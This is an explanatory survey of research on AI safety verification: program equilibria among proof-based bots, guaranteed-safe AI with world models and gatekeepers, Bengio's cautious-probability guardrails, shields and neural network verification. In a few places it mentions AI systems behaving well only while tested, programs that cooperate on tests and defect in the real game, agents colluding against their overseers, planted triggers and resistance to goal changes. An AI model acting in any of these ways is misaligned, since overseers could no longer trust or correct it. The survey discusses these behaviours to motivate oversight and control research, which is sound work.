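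In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9. For example, a player can choose CooperateBot two-thirds of the time, because an opponent who switches to DefectBot then gets 3 × 2/3 = 2 points, no more than by cooperating. The player cannot choose TitForTatBot all of the remaining time, because OBot exploits TitForTatBot, so they must sometimes choose DupocBot.

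Duclaux and colleagues simulated replicator dynamics to see which equilibrium a population would reach. In these dynamics, a program's share grows when its payoff is above the population's average. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, DupocBot survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

The result was nearly as strong under other assumptions. Two of the matches depend on whether short proofs of failure exist, and the main simulation assumes they do not. Assuming they do, 95.9 per cent of populations reached full cooperation. Adding CupodTrollBot and a similar program that defects only against DupocBot brought the figure to 97.5 per cent. However, every set of programs tested included DupocBot, so the simulations do not show whether cooperation would emerge without it.

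### Partial transparency

An AI company might let others query its model without revealing the weights. Duclaux and colleagues model such cases by giving each program a probability distribution over the eight possible opponents instead of the opponent's code. The program works out which candidates it would cooperate with, and cooperates if their total probability is at least α, the caution parameter. DupocBot loses its guarantee in this setting, because it may cooperate based on proofs about programs it is not playing.

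The distribution gives more probability to programs that resemble the real opponent. The experiments measured resemblance in two ways, by how often two programs make the same moves and by how similar their code is. The transparency level is the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. A level of 0 means the information reveals nothing about which program the opponent is, and a level of 1 means it identifies the opponent exactly. The table shows the lowest level at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

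| Caution α | Resemblance in behaviour | Resemblance in code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above these levels. Below them, the populations settled on mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling. If agents are supposed to check on each other, their cooperation may be collusion against the people they work for, so a designer might prefer to keep transparency low.

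The sharp thresholds depend on the assumption that short proofs of failure do not exist. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still wins at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears in separate ranges of low transparency. Duclaux and colleagues expect more transparency to increase cooperation among advanced language models too, but their experiments used only these small programs.

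Programs also need to learn something relevant to how their opponents will act. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the pure equilibria (those in which players do not randomise) then have the same outcomes as if the programs learned nothing about each other. For example, if the opponent sees only how a program behaves on a fixed set of tests, the program can cooperate on the tests and defect when it recognises the real game.

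### Rivals to proof

A program can run its opponent's code instead of searching for proofs. Oesterheld proposed one such program, the copier, in 2019. It has a small chance ε of cooperating outright, so when two copiers meet, the chain of simulations ends after 1/ε runs on average. If ε is 0.05, that is 20 runs, which takes far less computation than trying every proof up to length k. However, the copier has a risk of being exploited that DupocBot avoids. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer have since worked out which equilibria programs of this kind can achieve. According to Levine, supporters also consider simulation more robust and less mind-bending than the argument from Löb's theorem.

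Critch, Dennis and Russell reply that proof can be more efficient than simulation if a program first tries the hypotheses most likely to stop the programs from reasoning about each other in circles. This is plausible for two DupocBots, since people can find the cooperation argument without trying every string of symbols. But nobody has shown that such a search would work against unfamiliar programs, so simulation seems more practical for now.

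Another alternative replaces programs with numbers that the players adjust by learning. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, let each player i choose a parameter θᵢ, and set the probability that i cooperates with player j to

> σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour depends on the other's parameter. Both players then adjust their own parameters in whichever direction increases their own payoff. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone. Starting near θ = 0, where both cooperate about half the time, the players move towards cooperation if γ exceeds

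> γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S).

With the payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 used above, γ* is 1/3. If a player raises its parameter slightly, its own probability of cooperating rises by a small amount δ, which lowers its expected payoff by δ points. The other player's probability of cooperating rises by γδ, which raises the first player's expected payoff by 3γδ points. The first player therefore gains overall if 3γ is greater than 1.

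In simulations of four standard games, the switch to cooperation occurred close to the predicted value. The formula describes only the first steps of learning, so Todorov and colleagues add a separate test of whether the end point is an equilibrium. They also assume that each player has full access to the other's parameter.

The model leaves out much of what makes cooperation difficult. When γ is fixed, neither player can choose to ignore the other, as DefectBot does, so an equilibrium in this model is stable against fewer alternatives than a program equilibrium. Todorov and colleagues partly address this with a small neural network that learns how strongly to respond to each parameter. Networks that started with a coupling above the threshold reached cooperation, but those that started with no coupling often failed to find it, even though they could represent it.

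## The case for proof as an outside check on AI systems

A program like DupocBot has to find a proof before it can act on one, and the search may take far too long. Other researchers would leave the search to the AI system that wants to act, or to its developer, and have people check only the finished proof. The system can then be any program, even one whose inner workings nobody understands.

### Code that carries its own proof

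The most ambitious version comes from *Provably safe systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. They assume that people will one day face AI systems that are better than any human at hacking and manipulation. Such a system could fake evidence that it is safe, but it could not prove a false theorem from true axioms. The program that checks the proof can also be very simple. Metamath, a language for formal proofs, has a checker with about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. Anyone who trusts those lines and the axioms can accept a proof from an AI system they do not trust.

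The idea builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. A program arrives with a proof that it obeys a stated rule, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Early versions covered modest rules such as type safety (roughly, never treating one kind of data as another). Tegmark and Omohundro want much more demanding rules, and they expect machine learning to find proofs too complex for people to devise. AI would also discover the algorithms and write the code, while people would keep control of the specification and the proof checker.

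Tegmark and Omohundro think neural networks are too messy inside to verify, so the program that finally runs would usually not be one. They argue that networks are special because they learn well, and that once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code could run just as efficiently. An AI system might write out what it has learned as code, or researchers might recover the algorithm by studying the network's internal workings. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that the first route may need an AI as capable as a human, which some researchers think would be too late. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that language models could write formally verified code with success rates of 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. His claim that smarter networks will let people extract a larger share of what the networks have learned is still a conjecture.

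Proofs about software don't protect people from an attacker who can run unproved software elsewhere. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore also want hardware that will not operate without a proof. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. Chips would not run the uncertified design program, DNA synthesisers would not make the sequence, and the drones would not fly. In an earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explained that he means "provable" in the strong sense that the laws of physics rule out the harm.

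The proposal would start by securing nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then the chips that run AI and the factories that make them. Some specifications are already easy to write, for example that nobody can log in without valid credentials, or that a chip stops working after a certain date. These would be valuable even if nobody ever managed to define "do not harm humans".

Tegmark and Omohundro's subtitle describes provably safe systems as "the only path to controllable AGI", meaning AI with general human-level abilities. Their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which he proved before his incompleteness theorems. By this theorem, a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies them. Since a computer has only finitely many states, they conclude that if no proof of its safety exists, there must be a way to make it unsafe, and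 a powerful adversary may find it.

This is correct for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, since checking every state would amount to a proof. But that proof may be too long to produce, because even a 300-bit memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. A developer without a proof therefore cannot tell whether the system is unsafe or is safe but has a proof that is too long. The argument is a good reason to build systems simple enough to have short proofs, but it does not show that every other system will fail.

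### Why its supporters think testing is not enough

In 2024 Tegmark, Omohundro and fifteen other researchers proposed a broader family of methods, which they call guaranteed safe AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), they argue that tests can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer could even plant a trigger for dangerous behaviour that testers would find practically impossible to detect unless they knew what it was.

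Tests can support a numerical claim. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if an automated car drives a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That inference is generous, because a car that fails once in a million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of a perfect record. The claim also assumes that road conditions stay the same, but human drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to automated cars.

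That assumption is harder to defend for a capable AI system. The system might recognise a test and behave well only until the test is over, and using it will create situations that nobody tested. Adversaries will also look for inputs that the testers missed. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in highly capable systems, and that developers should have to show why a system is safe before they deploy it.

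Some advocates of proof compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory helped bring the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Engineers achieved this without machine-checked proofs, so the example supports calculating safety from a good theory more than it supports formal proof.

### World model, specification and verifier

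A guaranteed safe AI system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification φ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model m. For example, φ(π, m) could be the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes or bounds φ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range.

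The world model returns a set of distributions because people often do not know which one is right. For example, nobody can say exactly how likely a pedestrian is to step into the road, so the model can list several ways the pedestrian might behave. The verifier must show that the system is safe in every case.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if someone managed to build it:

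| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess safety | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Plain language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
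| 4 | Simplifications of physical laws, with a proof that they are faithful | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI writes and people audit part by part | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
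| 7 | | Everything people might want in every context | The same search, starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known bound on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A bound that the true probability of failure cannot exceed |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. The lower levels are mostly forms of testing, so the scale moves gradually from ordinary evaluation to proof. Level 10 adds little to a formal proof at level 9, because people need to understand only the checker. One system can combine levels, for example by using a very strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

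The difficulty varies enormously between tasks. For translating a program from C to Rust, the specification can require the new program to do the same as the old one without certain security flaws, and the world model need only describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. An AI doctor would need a model of the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to doubts that anyone can model the world well enough by arguing that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

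Written assumptions have political advantages too. Regulators and the public can dispute a specification they can read. Countries or companies that distrust each other can check the same certificate, much as nuclear treaties have depended on each side being able to verify what the other does. Verification might also become cheaper with use, because developers could reuse specifications and tools for each new system, whereas they have to pay for a full set of tests every time.

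### One action through a gatekeeper

A gatekeeper uses these components to decide whether an AI system may carry out an action. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the parts that an automated car would need. With invented numbers, one decision might go as follows:

1. The driving system, a neural network, proposes to overtake a cyclist in the next five seconds.
2. The gatekeeper passes the plan and the current sensor readings to the world model. The model allows for a cyclist who rides straight on, one who drifts outwards and one who swerves round a pothole, but it has no probabilities for which of these will happen.
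3. The verifier calculates an upper bound on the probability of a collision in each case, and gets 1 in 50 million, 1 in 5 million and 1 in 200,000. The bound for the plan is the worst of these, 1 in 200,000.
4. The specification allows at most 1 in a million, so the gatekeeper rejects the plan and a simple backup controller keeps the car behind the cyclist. If the bound had been low enough, the car would have overtaken.
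5. A monitor keeps comparing the sensor readings with what the model allows. If the model assumes a dry road and the car starts to slide on ice, the guarantee no longer applies. The backup controller then takes over and brings the car to a safe stop.

The backup controller is essential because switching off the controls of a moving car would be dangerous. It needs its own guarantee, with a shorter list of safety rules and a world model with fewer assumptions. The monitor must also detect the problem while there is still time to stop.

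Limiting the risk of each action is not enough, because small risks add up over many manoeuvres, just as they do over many rewrites. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want society to decide how much total risk is acceptable, for example as a number of accidents per year.

The risk from errors in the model also grows with each step. If the verifier has proved a plan safe for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the plan is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.1 per cent, this lower bound is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. One precaution is to approve a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or hand over to its backup.

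*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can stop every dangerous program and allow every safe one, if the danger depends on what the programs do when they run. Any gatekeeper that lets nothing dangerous through will therefore also block some safe behaviour. For AI agents that use software tools, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) recommends symbolic guardrails, a simpler and already available kind of gatekeeper that enforces fixed rules without relying on a language model to interpret them. Each guardrail enforces only a specific class of requirements, which is much less than guaranteeing an action's effects on the world.

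### Bengio's cautious probabilities

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who also worked on the guaranteed safe AI proposal, keeps the gatekeeper but replaces the proof with a cautious probability estimate. His system learns many possible theories of the world from data, so nobody has to choose a single model and prove things about it.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) works out how such a system could limit harm without knowing which theory is true. The system gives each theory a prior probability and updates it as observations arrive. Let p be the prior probability of the true theory and δ a small number such as 5 per cent. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's updated probability never falls below δp. The reasoning is the same as for Wu and colleagues' statistical certificates, except that the reciprocal of the true theory's updated probability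 replaces the stake.

Now choose a threshold α below δp and keep every theory whose updated probability is at least α. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always among those kept, so for any action:

> true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm that any kept theory gives

For example, if p is 1 per cent and δ is 5 per cent, then δp is 0.0005 and α can be 0.0004. Suppose one theory, with probability 0.99, puts the risk of an action at one in a million, and another, with probability 0.001, puts it at 20 per cent. The weighted average is about 0.02 per cent, which might seem acceptable. The cautious rule uses 20 per cent and blocks the action.

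Nobody knows p, so choosing α is partly guesswork. If the true theory is not on the list, the bound guarantees nothing. A very low α also keeps many far-fetched theories, any of which could block a useful action. Dalrymple and colleagues add that exact updating usually takes too much computation, so a neural network would have to approximate it. A real guardrail would therefore produce only an estimate, even though the inequality is a theorem.

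Bengio's approach also does without the simple checker. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio considers it very important that the guardrail be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. A 300-line program can check a proof from a much more capable system, but it cannot judge how likely a new drug is to hurt someone. The guardrail must therefore be a powerful trained system too, and people need a reason to trust it.

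Bengio has tried to supply that reason in much of his recent work. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that develops safe AI, with about $30 million in funding, according to TRT World. Its main project is Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely things are without having goals of its own. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that people could trust such a system when it expresses high confidence, because it might withhold something it knows but would not lie.

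*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises the mathematical safety case for the predictor that LawZero released in July 2026. Training would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system learned to explain what people write without adopting their goals. It would also never reward the system for the effects of its answers, a property called consequence invariance. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to mislead people consistently across many answers. LawZero argues that nothing in training encourages this, and that the training objective penalises the inaccurate probabilities needed to do it.

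The safety case depends on assumptions that LawZero still proposes to test in experiments. It also covers only the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals. Even without hidden goals, the predictor could make mistakes, people could misuse it, and an agent built on it would need a separate safety argument. Bengio has a theoretical reason to expect an honest guardrail, but has not yet demonstrated that one can keep up with a leading AI agent.

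*AI and World Models* (2026) suggests combining the two approaches in what it calls Engineer AI. Neural networks would propose designs and proofs that the designs are safe, and conventional software would check the proofs. This would bring back the simple checker wherever a formal proof is possible, though the world model the proofs rely on would still come from machine learning.

### How much comes from the earlier research on agents

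Advocates of provable safety have clear ties to the earlier research on agents. Omohundro thanks Yudkowsky, Critch, Ramana Kumar and former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor for helpful discussions. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2019 interview with Kumar about self-reference, also backs LawZero. These ties show that the two groups talked, but not which ideas passed between them.

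Omohundro's own work is a more direct link. In 2008 he argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals. MIRI's work on tiling agents addressed the related question of how an agent can keep its goal while rewriting itself. If dangerous behaviour is the default, demanding evidence of safety before deployment also makes sense. Tegmark and Omohundro trace their proposal partly to Omohundro's 2013 paper *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, which discusses these tendencies and suggests using formal methods to build limited but provably safe systems.

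The technical methods come mostly from engineering. By about 2000, engineers routinely used automated provers to check chip designs and critical software, and programmers later built seL4, the core of an operating system, with a proof that it works as specified. Control engineers prove that a robot or drone will stay within a safe region. Dalrymple and colleagues take their demand for guarantees before deployment from the rules for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. They cite MIRI's 2015 paper on corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to accept correction, but none of its work on Löb's theorem or tiling. They credit Eric Drexler's Open Agency Model with the idea of separating the specification, the problem-solving and the checking. They say a major reason for writing the paper was the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley, where four of them saw how similar their plans were.

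The gatekeeper closely resembles Fallenstein and Soares's suggester-verifier, including the fallback that takes over when a check fails. But Dalrymple and colleagues do not cite that design, and verified controllers and backup systems were already familiar in engineering, so the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing.

The earlier work was so difficult because it required the AI system to reason by proof and know about itself. The newer proposals drop this requirement, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow the system to remain uninterpretable. People decide which formal system to trust, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise, and each new AI system has to satisfy the same checker.

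Even replacing the checker does not bring the obstacle back, as long as the new checker provably accepts only proofs the old one would accept. This is a claim about two programs, so the formal system does not have to prove its own soundness. The obstacle would return if an AI system itself had to justify believing what the checker accepts. Tegmark and Omohundro avoid this by leaving the choice of checker to people.

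## How a safety property of a world model is proved

The verifier in a guaranteed safe AI system has to bound the probability of harm in a world model. If the model has a manageable number of states, a computer can calculate the probability directly. If it has infinitely many, as when positions and speeds are continuous, engineers look for a certificate instead. A proof about a system that contains a neural network also needs bounds on what the network can output.

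### Model checking on finite models

Probabilistic model checking starts from a list of states and the probability of moving from any state to any other. For example, a system's position could be a whole number that starts at 0, with danger at 7. At each step, the system moves one place towards danger with probability 1/3 and one place away with probability 2/3. For now, we assume that it stops permanently if it reaches a safe state at −3.

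Let p(x) be the probability of ever reaching danger from position x. Then p(7) = 1 and p(−3) = 0, and each of the nine positions in between gives an equation:

> p(x) = (1/3) × p(x+1) + (2/3) × p(x−1)

The nine equations in nine unknowns have one solution, p(x) = (2^(x+3) − 1)/1023. The risk from 0 is therefore 7/1023, or about 0.68 per cent.

For large models, a model checker usually approximates the solution. It gives danger the value 1 and every other state the value 0, then repeatedly replaces each value with the weighted average on the right-hand side. After n rounds, the value at x is the probability of reaching danger within n steps. These values approach the true risk from below, so a tool that stops early understates the risk unless it also computes an upper bound.

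If a controller can choose between actions, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP). The model checker covers every possible controller by using the riskiest action at each state. It can treat uncertain probabilities the same way. If the chance of a step towards danger could be anything from 1/3 to 0.4, the worst-case risk in the example is about 4.2 per cent.

Many specifications concern the order of events. For example, a robot must not enter a road until the light has changed. Engineers write these specifications in a temporal logic. The model checker then adds to each state a record of what has happened so far, so the question is again whether the system can reach a bad state.

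The drawback of model checking is the number of states. A model with 20 variables that take ten values each has 10²⁰ states. Model checkers can group similar states together, but sometimes too many groups remain to check.

### A certificate worked in full

Without the berth at −3, the system can drift away forever, so there are infinitely many equations. A certificate avoids solving them. It is a function V that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

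- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 at every dangerous state.
- From any other state, the expected next value of V is no higher than its present value.

Mathematicians call a process with the last property a supermartingale. If all three conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching danger is at most the value of V at the start.

For the drifting system, let V(x) = 2^(x−7). This is always positive, and V(7) = 2⁰ = 1. The expected next value is:

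> (1/3) × 2^(x−6) + (2/3) × 2^(x−8) = 2^(x−7) × (2/3 + 1/3) = V(x)

The bound follows in four steps:

1. Stop the system if it reaches 7. The average of V over all possible runs then stays at V(0) = 2⁻⁷ = 1/128, however many steps pass.
2. After n steps, every run that has reached danger has the value 1, and every other run has a value of at least 0.
3. The average is therefore at least the probability of having reached danger, so that probability is at most 1/128.
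4. This holds for every n, so the probability of ever reaching danger is also at most 1/128, or about 0.8 per cent.

The statistical certificates for self-modifying agents use the same argument, with the stake in place of V. The bound in this example is exact because runs that avoid danger drift away from it and V shrinks to zero along them, but most certificates give a bound above the true risk.

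A barrier certificate serves the same purpose for a deterministic system. It is a function that is at most 0 at every starting state and positive at every dangerous one. If no step can take the system from a value of 0 or less to a positive value, the system never reaches a dangerous state. Either kind of certificate may be hard to find, but checking the one in the example took one line of algebra.

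Suppose the true probability of a step towards danger is 0.4. The expected next value of V is then 0.4 × 2V + 0.6 × V/2 = 1.1V, so V grows by 10 per cent per step on average and the third condition fails. The real risk is (0.4/0.6)⁷ = (2/3)⁷, or about 5.9 per cent, which is 7.5 times the certified bound. The proof is still valid for the model, in which the probability is 1/3.

A designer who is unsure of the probability can choose a more cautious certificate. The function (3/2)^(x−7) meets all three conditions for every probability up to 0.4, so it guarantees a risk of at most 5.9 per cent across that range. However, the designer has to choose the range beforehand.

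### Shields for learned controllers

A shield is a gatekeeper for a controller that learns by trial and error, so that the controller can learn without causing an accident.

Suppose the drifting system also has a fast mode, which gets more work done but moves towards danger with probability 0.4. A shield might allow a fast step if the total risk, with all later steps slow, is at most 5 per cent. From position x, that risk is 1.1 × 2^(x−7), so the shield allows fast steps at positions up to 2 and requires slow ones from 3 upwards.

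This rule does not keep the risk within 5 per cent. At position 2, the shield calculates a risk of 3.4 per cent for a fast step, assuming that all later steps are slow. If the controller instead goes fast whenever the shield allows it, the true risk from position 2 is 6.1 per cent. A shield meant to limit total risk has to keep track of how much risk the controller has already taken. *ProSh* (2025) describes such a shield, which works on states that also carry information about risk.

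Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* that traditional shields also need a complete model of the environment to give long-term guarantees. Their method needs no such model and instead learns to estimate the probability that a whole course of action, not just the next step, will end safely. In simulated navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer without making the controller worse at its task. But the probability is a learned estimate rather than a guarantee. ProSh has a formal guarantee, but its strength depends on how accurately a learned component predicts future risk, and the theory mainly covers environments without randomness.

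*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps more of the original guarantee. Its shield uses a set of possible transition probabilities, and the paper proves that it allows exactly the policies that are safe under the worst of them. If the set is estimated from observations of the real environment, the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty. More observations narrow the set, so the shield can block less.

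### Bounds on a neural network's output

A proof about a neural controller has to cover every input the controller might receive. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Take a tiny network that computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and suppose we want to prove that y is at most 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1. There are several ways to try:

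- **Intervals.** Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This is too weak, because it ignores the fact that the two units cannot both output 1.
- **Straight lines.** On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When we add them, x cancels and y is at most 1.
- **Splitting.** If we treat negative and positive x separately, one unit is always 0 in each case. Even intervals then show that y is at most 1.

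The best verifiers use linear bounds and split the problem into cases when these bounds are too loose. Each unit that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 50 such units can produce about 10¹⁵ cases.

An annual competition compares these tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. A typical problem is to determine whether an image classifier keeps its answer when every pixel changes slightly. The main track had 3,373 problems, many with time limits of a few minutes or less. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. *Vibecheck*, a verifier that two researchers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108.

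The participants themselves vote on which sets of problems count towards the main track, so these figures do not mean that verification works for 94 per cent of networks. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but the two image classifiers built as vision transformers, a design closer to that of language models, have at most 76,000. Some larger networks also contain vision transformers, but they take only four or five input numbers. Even networks trained to be easy to verify can be difficult. One such network correctly classifies 85.4 per cent of a standard set of small photographs. Given 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved that the network was right and would stay right under tiny changes to the image for only 60.3 per cent of the photographs. It ran out of time on 14.3 per cent.

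The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a counterexample without supplying it. The winning tool made one such error, and the fourth-place tool made 94. Rounding is another source of error, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic but a real network computes with rounded numbers.

A neural network verifier is a large program, and people have to trust it unless it also produces a proof that a simpler program can check. This weakens the argument that people need to trust only a tiny proof checker. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

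### Learned certificates, controllers and world models

A certificate can be a neural network. Researchers train the network to meet the certificate's conditions at a sample of states, and a verifier then searches the whole region for a state where a condition fails. They add any such state to the training data. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the network is a valid certificate, however it was trained.

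The systems in the 2026 competition are small. One set of 12 problems concerns safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network has 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and includes both the controller and the system's dynamics. The verifier must show that every state the certificate classifies as safe satisfies the safety constraint, and that the system can never leave this set of states. The time limits for the 12 problems total less than 20 minutes. In another 80 problems, the verifier must prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable. The network has 275 parameters, and the combined time limit is a little over half an hour.

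Researchers can handle a larger system by verifying only a small part of it. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), a generative model plans a route, and a separate controller follows it. For a simulated quadcopter, the controller had two layers of 16 units, and the learned model of the vehicle's motion had three hidden layers of 64. The verifier computed a region containing every position the vehicle could reach while following the plan, so it could certify the plan without analysing the planner.

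Cameras are harder, because nobody can write a formula for every image a camera might produce. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the camera with a learned world model of about 29,000 parameters. The model takes a car's situation and a few numbers describing conditions such as lighting, and produces a 32-by-32-pixel image. The proof covers a stated range of physical conditions, which may change from frame to frame. Earlier work used image generators whose variation came from random noise, so it was hard to say which real conditions a proof covered.

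The task is emergency braking. One network estimates the distance to an obstacle from the image, and another decides how hard to brake, 20 times a second for up to 12 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues divide the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and treat each cell as follows:

1. Simulate many starting points and conditions. If any run ends in a collision, mark the whole cell as unsafe.
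2. Otherwise, bound the images the model can produce, then the distance estimates, the braking commands and the car's next positions and speeds. Repeat this for each time step.
3. If the bounds become too loose, split the cell into smaller problems or analyse several steps together.
4. If that is not enough, work backwards from the collisions and show that the states reached halfway cannot lead to one.

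| Model of the camera | Method | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier greyscale generator | Earlier verifier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Earlier greyscale generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Almost all the undecided cells in the last row are ones the program had not yet reached, and finishing them could bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours. By a rough calculation from the car's maximum braking force, nearly a third of the starting states leave too little room to stop whatever the controller does, so the large number of unsafe cells is a poor measure of the controller.

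Verification takes much more computation as the network that processes the image gets larger. In about ten GPU-hours, Akinwande and colleagues could verify 120 cells with a network of 98,000 parameters, but only ten with a network of 1.73 million parameters that uses attention, the main mechanism in transformers. The larger network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate.

The guarantee applies to the world model and not to a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely the generated images matched simulated ones, but have no proof connecting the two. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version, and use the symbolic version to detect and correct departures from the specification. The proposal is a research programme and not yet a working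 system.

### Proofs about trained networks themselves

A proof that small changes to one image are harmless doesn't apply to other images. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) aims to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs. It uses mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. Researchers who understand the algorithm should be able to prove that it works without trying every input.

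They trained 151 transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had a single attention layer and about 8,300 parameters. The networks turned out to give larger numbers much more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each unit of size, and to copy whatever got the most weight. Gross and colleagues then compared several kinds of proof:

- Running the network on all 16.8 million inputs gives its exact accuracy, 99.9 per cent on average, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.
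- Because attention takes a weighted average, the network must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones with at most three different numbers. A proof based on this fact takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent.
- A still shorter proof assumes the worst about different parts of the network separately. It takes about 2²¹ operations and guarantees 70.2 per cent.

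Better understanding therefore made shorter proofs possible, but the guarantees became weaker. The main difficulty was small errors that researchers could not explain. For example, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which has a simple approximation. The approximations work well together in practice, but a proof has to allow for their errors reinforcing each other, and this made the guarantee worthless.

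Later work extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) obtained guarantees for many networks trained on an algebraic task. Where the proof failed, the network often did not use the algorithm the researchers had proposed, so attempting the proof also tested their explanation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explained a layer that earlier studies of networks for modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) had treated as a black box.

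Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate this with a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity in many layers of a network with a single set of features. The proof compares the crosscoder's description with the real activity, layer by layer. An error in one layer can grow in the next. If each layer could double the error, an error in the first layer could be about 1,000 times as large ten layers later.

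The researchers tried the method on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories. They obtained meaningful bounds within single layers, but none for the whole model. GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, over 5,000 times as many as the model they tested.

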